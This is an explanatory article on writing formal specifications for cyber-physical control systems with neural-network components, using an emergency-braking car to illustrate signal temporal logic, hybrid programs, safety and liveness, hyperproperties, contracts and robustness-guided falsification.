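# Writing formal specifications for control systems with learned components: safe, unsafe and malicious behaviour

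## What a formal specification of such a system contains

In a cyber-physical system, computers control a physical process through sensors and actuators. Examples include cars with driver assistance, aircraft under autopilot and insulin pumps. A growing number of these systems include a learned component, which is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what the system must and must never do, exact enough that two people who apply it to the same behaviour reach the same verdict.

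Learned components are hard to specify directly. A mathematician can define the correct result of a sorting routine in one line, but there is no such definition for a network that finds cars in photographs, because nobody can say in terms of pixels what a car is. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle first, since this can be described in distances and speeds, and turning to the network afterwards.

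### The control loop

Automatic emergency braking is the usual example. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) models a car whose camera photographs the road ahead. A neural network detects obstacles by classifying each image. Conventionally programmed control software uses the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to set the acceleration or braking. The brakes are the actuator, and the moving car is the plant, the engineers' word for the physical process under control. The system is a closed loop because slowing the car changes the next picture the camera takes, which the network then classifies.

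Because the network runs inside a control loop, the effect of an error depends on how far away the obstacle is and how long the error lasts. If the network misses an obstacle in one image at 100 metres, it will probably detect it in the next image, and the miss does no harm. The same miss, repeated over half a second at 30 metres, can end in a collision. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, showed two misclassifications by one image classifier in the braking example, of which only the second was a real hazard. An error rate measured on a set of photographs would count them equally.

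*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) distinguishes networks that only perceive, as in the braking car, from end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into commands, as in an experimental self-driving system from Nvidia. A perception network gives the control software a quantity with a physical meaning, such as a distance in metres, and an engineer can state how accurate it has to be. An end-to-end network has no such intermediate quantity, so a requirement on it has to concern the brake or steering command itself. Networks also work outside control loops, for instance in deciding loan applications. There the network is the whole system, and its decision does not alter the next input the way braking alters the next image.

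Real designs often mix learned and conventional sensing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a verification tool of that name, describes a braking car that measures distance with a radar, a laser sensor, and a camera with a neural network, and passes on the median of the three readings.

### System, environment and property

A formal claim about such a loop needs a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The claim is that S, running together with E, satisfies Φ, written S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. For the braking car, S describes the camera, network, software, brakes and vehicle. E describes how obstacles may move, how suddenly they may appear, and what the weather may be.

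Without E, Φ is false for every car, because an obstacle could appear one metre in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and no brake could stop it in time. If E is too restrictive, allowing only stationary obstacles and dry roads, the claim is true but of little use. Formal methods traditionally use an environment model that allows somewhat more than can really happen, so that a proof errs on the side of caution. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warn that for rush-hour traffic this produces so many spurious bug reports that verification loses its value.

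For Φ, Seshia and colleagues write the braking requirement as

G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ]

where AV is the automated vehicle, the two x's are the positions of the vehicle and of an object near it, and G means "at every moment". While the vehicle moves, its distance from the object must exceed Δ; Dreossi and colleagues use 5 metres. The formula is in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on real-valued signals with time limits. It makes no mention of the network. The manufacturer can retrain the network or replace it with a radar, and Φ stays as it was.

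Specifying means writing down S, E and Φ. Verifying means trying to establish that every possible behaviour of S in E meets Φ. If verification finishes, it either confirms this or produces a counterexample, which is a run that violates Φ. Testing means running the system some number of times and checking whether each run meets Φ. A single failed run refutes the claim that Φ always holds, but passed runs cannot establish it for the runs nobody tried. For these systems the number of untried runs is enormous, since a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values. Dreossi and colleagues therefore search for counterexamples, which they call falsification, and say that one cannot expect a proof of correctness for the kind of models they treat.

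Driving the car on real roads does not close the gap either. In a 2016 study cited in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021), Kalra and colleagues estimated that a fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to establish reliability by testing alone. Simulated runs from a stated distribution of road conditions can, however, support a claim about the probability of failure under those conditions. A tester still needs the specification as much as a prover does, because without Φ nobody can say which runs failed.

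### Traces, safety and liveness

All the definitions that follow rest on the trace, the record over time of every variable in one run. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 42 metres away, the system needs half a second to react, and full braking takes 8 metres per second off the speed every second. A few rows of the trace look like this:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Brakes |
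|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 42 | 20 | off |
| 0.5 | 32 | 20 | on |
| 1.5 | 16 | 12 | on |
| 2.5 | 8 | 4 | on |
| 3.0 | 7 | 0 | on |

The car stops 7 metres short, and the 5-metre requirement holds throughout. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the car would stop 3 metres short and break the requirement. The gap would fall to 5 metres after about 2.5 seconds, with the car still moving at almost 6 metres per second.

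A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or violates on its own. Mathematically, it is the set P of acceptable traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it when T ⊆ P. The minimum gap is a trace property because an inspector can judge the slower car from that car's record alone.

It is also a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one where every trace that violates it has a point after which no continuation can repair the violation. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls the part of the trace up to that point a bad prefix. In the slower car's trace, the bad prefix ends at about 2.5 seconds, and nothing the car does after that can undo the violation. The technical term is broader than the everyday word. For example, serving requests in the order they arrive is also a safety property, though violating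 it may hurt nobody.

A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that the car eventually releases its brakes after an obstacle has left the lane. Every finite stretch of a run has some continuation that would satisfy the property. A car that has stood still for an hour may yet release its brakes in the next minute, so no finite test can refute the requirement. This makes pure liveness awkward in engineering practice, and adding a deadline solves the problem. "Releases the brakes within 2 seconds" is a safety property, because a record of a little over 2 seconds can show a violation. A specification still needs a requirement of one of these two kinds, because a car that never moves satisfies the minimum-gap formula.

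Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the car may be required to come to a stop and keep its brakes on until then. The safety property is that the car never releases the brakes before it has stopped, and the liveness property is that it does stop. Separating them is useful because they need different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever, such as the car's speed, which drops by 0.8 metres per second in each tenth of a second of full braking.

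### Hyperproperties

Some requirements make sense only for a set of runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named these requirements hyperproperties and uses response times as an illustration. Suppose a car has three possible runs, with reaction times of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. The requirement "in each run the car reacts within 0.5 seconds" is a trace property, and the third run violates it. The requirement "the mean reaction time over all runs is below 0.5 seconds" is a hyperproperty, and it holds because the mean is about 0.47 seconds. Whether the slow run is acceptable under this second requirement depends on how fast the other runs are, so it can't be determined from that run's trace alone. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when the set T of all the system's traces is a member.

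Engineers usually develop a design by ruling out behaviours that an earlier version allowed. This always preserves a trace property that the earlier version satisfied, because a subset of acceptable traces contains only acceptable traces. But it can violate a hyperproperty, as Clarkson and Schneider point out. For example, removing the 0.2-second run from the braking car raises the mean to 0.6 seconds.

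Other hyperproperties compare runs in pairs. The temperature in the cabin, for example, should have no influence on braking. Stated precisely: take any two runs that begin in the same state, with the same events outside the car, and differ only in cabin temperature; the brake commands must agree throughout. In the notation of HyperLTL, a logic that adds quantifiers over traces to ordinary temporal logic and that Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys, this becomes roughly

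∀π ∀π′. ( start_π = start_π′ ∧ G (outside_π = outside_π′) ) → G (brake_π = brake_π′)

with π and π′ standing for the two runs. (The formula presumes a car whose model contains no element of chance.) The best-known requirement on neural networks, that small changes to an input should not change the output materially, belongs here as well. For one fixed image it is a trace property, as Seshia and colleagues note, but for all images it compares pairs. They add that properties of pairs are in theory not much harder to check than ordinary safety properties.

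### Contracts

Trace properties and hyperproperties can describe a whole car or any part of it. Engineers use contracts to derive properties of the whole from properties of its parts. A contract pairs an assumption about what a part receives with a guarantee about what it then delivers. Vin and colleagues write one for each stage of their braking car. The perception system delivers a distance within a given error of the true one. The control software commands full braking whenever the distance it receives is below a danger threshold that depends on speed. The vehicle, under full braking, loses at least a given amount of speed. Someone then has to prove that these guarantees together imply that the car does not hit the one in front. The numbers in the contracts must be consistent. For example, if perception may overstate the gap by 2 metres, the software has to begin braking 2 metres earlier.

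A part must meet its guarantee only while its assumption holds. In the same example, the radar's manufacturer guarantees accuracy if the vehicle ahead has a certain minimum width, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees it if there is no rain or snow. The camera network has no guarantee. When both assumptions hold, the median of the three readings is accurate however wrong the network is, because two accurate readings out of three always keep the median within the error bound. In a snowstorm the laser's assumption fails and this argument no longer applies, so Vin and colleagues have to test the perception system under such conditions. One contract can be supported by a proof, another by measurements and a third by a supplier's assurance, and their tool records the support for each.

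*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between parts don't preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. For example, a network may report a distance measured from the camera while the software treats it as measured from the front bumper. Both parts then satisfy their contracts, but the car stops a metre or two too far forward.

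### Safe, unsafe and malicious

As a first definition, a trace is safe if it satisfies the stated safety requirement and unsafe if it does not. A system is safe in a given environment if all its traces in that environment are safe. These judgements depend on Φ. Under the formula above, for example, a moving car with a gap of 5.1 metres is safe and one with a gap of 4.9 metres is unsafe.

Unlike "safe" and "unsafe", "malicious" concerns who or what caused a trace. For example, fog might make the car's distance sensor read 15 metres too long, so that the car brakes late and hits the obstacle. In a second run, somebody might cause the same error by shining a laser into the sensor. Researchers have demonstrated this method of attack on lidar, the laser sensor of many automated vehicles. If the trace records only gaps, readings, speeds and commands, these two unsafe runs can produce identical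 traces, even though only the second involved an attack.

One answer is to record the origin of the current distance reading in every state of the trace. "No outsider ever alters the distance reading" then becomes an ordinary safety property. This property can be used to check whether someone interfered, but not whether the interference made any difference. An engineer usually needs to know the latter, since the car might have crashed anyway. Finding out requires comparing the attacked run with runs in which nobody attacked, so the requirement becomes a relation between runs. It also needs an attacker model, which lists what the adversary may read or change, and when.

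Xiang and colleagues base their definitions on this comparison. In one, they ask if compromised sensors can affect whether a safety property holds. A car can pass this test without being safe. If its brakes are too weak to stop it in time even with accurate sensor readings, it is already unsafe, and an attacker who falsifies the distance reading does not change that.

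## Drawing the boundary and modelling the system

A trace records every variable of a system, so engineers have to decide which variables the system has before they can write requirements on traces. They do this by drawing a boundary. They describe what lies inside it in the system model S and what lies outside it in the environment model E, and they write down how each variable changes over time.

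A boundary around the software alone is too narrow for the braking car. Such a model contains no distances, so nobody can state in it that the car must not hit anything. Platzer (2011) argues in *Logic and Compositional Verification of Hybrid Systems* that engineers have to verify a train's control software and physics together, because whether the software is correct depends on how the train moves. A boundary can also be too wide. Seshia and colleagues note that, for a vehicle in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to name all the features of the environment that matter.

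One solution is to model a single loop within a larger system. The open-source driving software Autoware has four stages: perception, planning, control and the vehicle. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) models only control and the vehicle. The planned path is an input to this model, given as target points that may lie anywhere the car can feasibly reach. A proof about the model can establish that the car follows the path to within some tolerance, but not that the path avoids a parked lorry, because planning lies outside the boundary.

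For the braking car, the requirement concerns the distance d to the obstacle, so d belongs in the model. The distance changes with the speed v, and the speed changes with the acceleration a. The software can change a only when it runs, so the model also needs a clock t. Everything else is either a constant or left out of the model. For example, the tyres, the brake pads and the road surface together determine one constant B, the deceleration under full braking. Setting B to 6 metres per second squared is therefore an assumption about the condition of all three.

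### Hybrid programs

Software changes values in steps, as when the acceleration jumps from 2 to −6 because the car starts to brake. Speed and distance change continuously. A system with both kinds of change is a hybrid system, and a hybrid program describes one in a small programming language that has differential equations among its instructions. Xiang and colleagues use these seven constructs:

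| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | sets x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | sets x to any real number |
| `?Q` | continues if the condition Q holds, and otherwise ends the run |
| `α; β` | runs α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β |
| `α*` | repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| `x′ = f & Q` | changes x according to the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q holds |

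Models of control systems usually have the form `(ctrl; plant)*`. In `ctrl`, the software reads the variables and sets new commands, and no time passes. In `plant`, the physical process follows its differential equations under those commands. The asterisk means that these two steps repeat indefinitely.

Several of the constructs leave open what happens next. Platzer (2025) explains in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* that this reflects the uncertainty of the real world. If a modeller doesn't know whether another vehicle will accelerate or brake, the program joins both options with ∪, without assigning them probabilities, and a proof has to cover both.

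Claims about hybrid programs are written in differential dynamic logic. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds in every state where a run of α can end, and ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one run ends in a state where φ holds. A safety claim typically has the form "precondition → [program] requirement". This form refers only to the states where runs end, but a differential equation can stop at any moment and a loop can stop after any number of rounds, so every moment of a longer run is also the end of a shorter one. The claim therefore covers every moment of a run, as a claim using the operator G ("at every moment") would.

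### The braking car

Xiang and colleagues take from Platzer a model of a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle:

```
ψ      ≡  2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)
ctrl   ≡  ((?ψ; a := A) ∪ (a := −B)); t := 0
plant  ≡  d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε

A ≥ 0 ∧ B ≥ 0 ∧ 2Bd > v²  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] d > 0
```

Each time the software runs, the car may brake at B, or it may accelerate at A if the condition ψ holds. The domain includes v ≥ 0 because a braking car stops instead of reversing. The limit t ≤ ε means that the software runs again within ε seconds, which assumes that the processor never misses a deadline. Without this limit, the car could accelerate for ten minutes between two runs, and no condition in `ctrl` could prevent a collision.

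To derive ψ, take the worst case, in which the car accelerates for the full interval ε and then brakes as hard as it can. During the interval it covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. Stopping from a speed u takes a distance of u²/(2B). The car therefore avoids the obstacle if

d > vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2B)

Multiplying both sides by 2B and collecting terms gives 2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε), which is ψ.

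With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, pure braking takes 400/12 = 33.3 metres. If the car first accelerates for one interval, it travels 2.0 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, then needs another 34.0 metres to stop. So ψ requires a distance of more than 36.0 metres. A car 35 metres from the obstacle stops 1.7 metres short if it brakes at once, but hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s if it accelerates for one more interval before braking. Lengthening the interval to ε = 0.5 s increases the required distance to 47.0 metres.

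(The requirement d > 0 only rules out contact. To keep a gap of 5 metres as well, one writes d − 5 in place of d throughout, and the 36.0 metres become 41.0.)

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle uses the inequality 2Bd > v², which means the car still has room to stop. The precondition makes it true at the start. Under braking, 2Bd and v² both fall at the rate 2Bv, so their difference stays the same. Under acceleration the difference shrinks, but ψ ensures it is still positive after ε seconds. The inequality also implies d > 0, so the car has not reached the obstacle. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs, can check this argument mechanically.

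Once the car in this model has stopped with its brakes on, any further motion would make v negative, so the differential equations cannot run and time in the model stops. This does not invalidate a safety claim, but it would invalidate a claim that something happens within 2 seconds of stopping. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) avoids the problem in its model of a highway car by adding a step that sets the acceleration to zero when a braking car comes to rest.

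`ctrl` limits what the software may do without describing any particular software. Prebet and colleagues call this a control envelope, and a proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays within it, learned or conventional. The neural network in their car outputs three numbers, one each for braking, keeping the speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest number. In their hybrid program, the three numbers may take any values, and a test then removes the choices that could lead to a collision. The same test is also a condition the real network must meet.

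### Physical and sensed values

The model so far cannot represent a network that only perceives, because the variable d stands both for the real distance to the obstacle and for the number that the software uses in ψ. Suppose the obstacle is 35 metres away and the network outputs 40. Setting d to 40 would move the obstacle five metres back, and leaving it at 35 would remove the error.

Xiang and colleagues therefore split each measured quantity in two. The physical values d_p and v_p follow the differential equations, while the sensed values d_s and v_s are what the software believes. The control step becomes

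```
ctrl  ≡  v_s := v_p; d_s := d_p; ((?ψ; a := A) ∪ (a := −B)); t := 0
```

with d_s and v_s in ψ. The car behaves exactly as before, but perfect sensing is now a visible assumption that an engineer can weaken. For a network whose distance is accurate to within 2 metres, one replaces `d_s := d_p` with

```
d_s := *; ?(d_p − 2 ≤ d_s ≤ d_p + 2)
```

The software must then allow for the error, so ψ uses d_s − 2 instead of d_s. An attacker who controls the sensor corresponds to `d_s := *` with no test after it.

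An engineer needs both d_s and d_p to state how accurate the network has to be, since accuracy relates the two. The model also needs both to represent readings going out of date. The sensed distance changes only when the software runs, so at 20 m/s it is up to 2 metres too long by the end of a 0.1-second interval. The term vε in the derivation of ψ already allows for this. The requirement has to concern the physical distance, because a car whose sensor had stuck at 40 metres would satisfy d_s > 0 while driving into the obstacle.

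### Automata and simulators as models

A hybrid automaton is a graph that represents the same kind of system. Each node is a mode, such as "accelerating" or "braking", with its own differential equations. Each arrow specifies the condition under which the system may change modes and any values that change when it does. Platzer describes a simplified train in both notations. One can mechanically translate any hybrid automaton into a hybrid program, but for the train the translation takes five lines and a program written directly takes one. The shorter program is also easier to verify. Proof rules split a program into parts that can be proved separately. For example, one can prove a safety claim about `α ∪ β` by proving it for α and then for β.

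An automaton is useful when a design has several distinct modes, because it makes the modes and the transitions between them easy to see. The choice also depends on the available tools. SpaceEx, which works on hybrid automata, focuses on piecewise linear systems, according to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), whereas KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, also accepts nonlinear differential equations. No algorithm can decide every claim about systems with such equations, so developers construct the proofs partly by hand, as Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS*.

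A simulator is also a model, but it computes one run at a time. It can contain the real control software and a detailed vehicle, which are usually too complicated for a proof. Ishii combined proof with simulation, first proving properties of a simplified hybrid program and then running the real Autoware controller on 163 driving tasks in two simulators. Ishii cut the recordings into short stretches, each ending when the car reached or missed a target point. A script checked whether the assumptions of the proved model held in each stretch.

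With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the car met all the assumptions and reached the target in 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. It never missed the target in a stretch where it met the assumptions. This is good evidence that the assumptions are the right ones, but about one stretch in ten began in a state that the proof does not cover.

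A simulator can also differ from the written model. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, the specification defined "brake" as a deceleration. In the simulator's default configuration, the same command lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a second controller then brought the car to that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would speed up when commanded to brake, because its new target would be 15. The proof did not apply to networks trained in this configuration. The researchers trained a new network with direct control of the brakes, and their analysis still found 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the simulator's default environment.

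### The environment and the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of specified conditions under which a system is meant to work, for example "motorways, in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h". In a formal specification, each condition must be written as a restriction on a variable or constant. "Without snow" might become a braking deceleration of B ≥ 6 m/s², and the speed limit becomes v ≤ 36 m/s. The restrictions affect each other. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 36 m/s needs 108 metres to stop, so the speed limit is safe only if the car can detect an obstacle from at least that far away.

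Conditions that vary during a drive go into the program. Fulton and Platzer model a car whose acceleration differs from the commanded one by a disturbance, which a slope or a gust of wind might cause. Calling the disturbance w, one adds

```
w := *; ?(w_min ≤ w ≤ w_max)
```

before `plant` and changes v′ = a to v′ = a + w. If w can be as much as 1 m/s², the brakes achieve only 5 m/s² in the worst case. The stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 33.3 to 40 metres, and the distance at which the car may still accelerate rises from 36.0 to 43.2. Fulton and Platzer reject the idea of leaving out disturbances that occur with a probability of only 5%, since they may still happen at some point on a long drive. If that were the probability in each 0.1-second interval, one would occur about every two seconds.

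A proof holds only while its assumptions do, so the car should be able to check them as it drives. Seshia and colleagues recommend assuming as little about the environment as the proof allows, but accepting a stronger assumption if the system can monitor it more easily. For instance, the car cannot measure B before it brakes, but it can measure rain and temperature, so a manufacturer might assume a dry road above 4 °C, even though many wet roads would give enough grip. KeYmaera X can derive such checks from the model. In each control cycle, the checks compare the measured position and speed with what the differential equations predict, and a mismatch means the guarantee no longer applies.

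Scenario languages also represent the environment as a program, but with probabilities. In Scenic, a program describes a type of situation, such as bumper-to-bumper traffic, and *Scenic* (2018) defines its meaning as a probability distribution over scenes. A scene fixes details such as the positions of all objects, the weather and the time of day. A program for the braking car might place the obstacle anywhere between 20 and 60 metres ahead with equal probability and make it rain in a fifth of all scenes. A `require` statement discards scenes that break a condition, such as that the obstacle must be in the car's lane. A simulator can then run each scene drawn from the program.

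Scenic can also describe behaviour over time. In an example from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), another car follows its lane until it comes within a set distance of the automated car, and then cuts in. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses Scenic programs to search labelled recordings for matching scenes, so that engineers can compare simulated results with real data.

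A hybrid program suits a claim about every obstacle within the stated limits, while a Scenic program suits testing and claims about how often the car fails. The same car may have a different failure rate if it rains in half of all scenes instead of a fifth.

### Assumptions that are too strong or too weak

If a modeller adds d > 0 to the domain of `plant`, reasoning that a distance is always positive, the differential equations can run only until just before a collision. The claim [(ctrl; plant)*] d > 0 then becomes provable for any controller, including one that always accelerates, so the proof is formally correct but provides no evidence that the controller is safe.

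The same mistake can be harder to see. Deleting the option to brake from `ctrl` leaves a car that can only accelerate, and only while ψ holds. Once the car is too close to the obstacle, the test of ψ fails and the run ends. Platzer compares a test to an assert statement, which stops an ordinary program when its condition is false. A real car would keep moving, but in the model no run reaches the obstacle, so a car without brakes counts as safe.

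At the other extreme, Platzer's first precondition for the train example requires only that the train has not yet passed the point where it must stop. The train may then start too close to that point to stop in time, so no controller can satisfy the safety claim. The disturbance can have the same effect if w_max is 6 m/s², because it can then cancel the car's brakes completely.

For the braking car with no disturbance, the precondition 2Bd > v² is the weakest possible, because it excludes only the starting states in which even immediate full braking fails. Prebet and colleagues choose the starting states of their highway model on the same principle.

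The test engineer faces this choice when writing a `require` statement. In the Scenic program with obstacles 20 to 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, a third of the scenes put the obstacle within 33.3 metres, too close for any car with these brakes to stop. Requiring more than 33.3 metres removes only those scenes. Requiring more than 50 metres would also remove the scenes in which reaction time matters, and a car that takes 0.8 seconds to react would pass every remaining test.

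## Writing the safety requirement for the whole system

With a model in place, an engineer can write the property Φ that the vehicle's traces must satisfy, usually starting from an English sentence. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) starts with "never cause a collision in traffic" and changes it twice before writing it as a formula. A trace records positions and speeds but not who caused what, so "never cause" becomes "never be in". "Never" also needs an end point, so it becomes "at no time within a stated period". The resulting requirement differs slightly in meaning from the original, because a car that another driver hits from behind at a red light violates it even though the car didn't cause the collision.

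### Signal temporal logic

Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. The simplest STL formula compares a quantity in the trace with a constant, as in d > 5. Larger formulas combine smaller ones:

| Formula | True at time t if |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | φ is false at t |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one of them is true at t |
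| G_[a,b] φ ("always") | φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| F_[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to t′ |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. A temporal operator without an interval covers the rest of the trace. The formula φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it is true whenever φ is false.

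Intervals count from the moment one evaluates the formula, which matters when operators are nested. In G_[0,60] F_[0,2] (v ≥ 10), the outer operator covers every moment of the first minute, and the inner operator covers the two seconds after each of those moments. At 37 seconds, for example, the car must be moving at 10 m/s or more at some moment between 37 and 39 seconds.

"Until" can express that the brakes stay on until the car stops, and that it stops within 5 seconds: brake U_[0,5] (v = 0). Definitions of this operator differ on exactly when the brakes must be on. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, require them to be on at the instant the car stops as well as before it, so a car that releases its brakes at that instant violates the formula. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview by Maler and Ničković,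 requires them to be on only before that instant, so the same car satisfies the formula. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires them to be on only from the start of the interval. With the interval [2,5], the car could then leave its brakes off for the first two seconds. A specification that uses "until" should therefore state which definition it follows.

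Two older logics are close relatives. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into system design, has the same temporal operators but no measured time, so it can express that braking follows eventually but not that it follows within half a second. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds the intervals, and Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, treat LTL as the part of it in which every interval runs from zero to infinity. STL adds comparisons between real numbers. A braking rule might read G (near → F brake) in LTL, G (near → F_[0,0.5] brake) in MTL, and G (d ≤ 40 → F_[0,0.5] (a ≤ −4)) in STL, where "near" and "brake" have become numbers that an engineer can check against a recording. (For the changing list of objects that a camera detects, researchers have developed other logics.)

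### Two requirements for the braking car

The first requirement is the one from Seshia and colleagues, with a minimum distance of 5 metres:

G (v > 0 → d > 5)

The second sets a deadline. Once an obstacle comes within 40 metres, the car must be slowing by at least 4 m/s² within half a second:

G ( ↑(d ≤ 40) → F_[0,0.5] (a ≤ −4) )

The arrow ↑ is an event operator, defined by Maler and Ničković, that is true at the moment a condition becomes true. In the first example trace, a car at 20 m/s started 42 metres from the obstacle and braked after half a second. Its gap reached 40 metres at 0.1 seconds and the brakes came on at 0.5 seconds, so it met the deadline with 0.1 seconds to spare. The car with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds missed the deadline by 0.1 seconds.

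Without ↑, the formula would apply at every moment when the obstacle is within 40 metres, including after the car has stopped. A stationary car has an acceleration of zero, so every successful stop would count as a violation.

The range of 40 metres suits a car travelling at 20 m/s, but at 5 m/s the same car needs less than 2 metres to stop, so the formula would make it brake hard unnecessarily. Replacing d ≤ 40 with d ≤ 2v fixes this, since 2v is the distance the car covers in two seconds, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s and 10 metres at 5 m/s. Donzé and Maler's definition permits any real-valued function of the variables in a comparison, so 2v − d ≥ 0 is a valid formula. The overview by Maler and Ničković uses a stricter grammar that compares single variables with constants, so the engineer would first have to add 2v − d to the trace as a separate variable.

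In both requirements, d is the physical distance, not the sensed one. Maler and Ničković count "eventually" as false if the event has not happened before the recording stops. If the recording ends 0.3 seconds after the obstacle comes into range, with the brakes still off, the car fails the requirement even though it still had time to brake. To avoid this, the engineer can end the interval of the outer G half a second before the recording ends.

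### The satisfaction margin

Under the first requirement, a car that stops 5.01 metres from the obstacle and a car that stops 50 metres away both pass. The satisfaction margin is a number that distinguishes them. (The STL literature calls it robustness.) Donzé and Maler define it step by step along the structure of the formula, writing ρ(φ, t) for the margin of φ at time t:

- ρ(f ≥ 0, t) is the value of f at time t, so the margin of d > 5 is d − 5.
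- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) is the smaller of the two margins, and ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) is the larger.
- ρ(G_[a,b] φ, t) is the smallest margin of φ between t + a and t + b, and ρ(F_[a,b] φ, t) is the largest.
- For φ U_[a,b] ψ, take each possible t′, find the smaller of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's smallest margin before t′, and keep the largest result.

Suppose somebody measures the distance to the car in front once a second:

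| Time (s) | d (m) | Margin of d > 5 | Margin of d > 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | −4 |

The margin of G (d > 5) is the smallest number in the third column, 0.5. The margin of F (d > 10), "the gap exceeds 10 metres at some time", is the largest number in the last column, 2. If both must hold, the margin of the combined requirement is the smaller of these, 0.5.

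A trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. A margin of zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) points out. For example, when d is exactly 5 metres, d ≥ 5 is true and d > 5 is false, but both have a margin of zero.

The size of the margin also guarantees that the verdict stays the same if every compared quantity changes by less than the margin at every moment. In the example, a sensor error of up to 0.4 metres in each reading could not have hidden a violation at any of the four moments. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the margin never overstates how much disturbance a trace can tolerate, though it may understate it. For instance, the formula (d > 5) ∨ (d ≤ 5) is true of every trace, so no disturbance can make it false, yet its margin is only 0.5 when d is 5.5 metres.

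### Searching, training and monitoring with the margin

The margin turns the search for failures into a minimisation problem. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the usual procedure. A program simulates a run, computes the margin, changes the inputs in a direction that seems to lower it, and repeats until the margin is negative or the budget runs out. When the obstacle first becomes visible at 42 metres, the example car stops 7 metres short of it, so G (d > 5) has a margin of 2. At 41 metres the margin is 1. A true-or-false verdict would be "pass" for both runs, but because the margin fell, the program tries shorter distances and finds a failure at 39 metres, where the margin is −1. The program needs only the inputs and outputs of the simulated system, so the system may contain a neural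 network of any size.

The minimum and maximum operations give the margin kinks and many local minima, according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Most searches therefore use heuristics that do not need derivatives, and this paper uses language models to find failures. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) instead applies optimal control to a learned approximation of the system under test to compute promising inputs.

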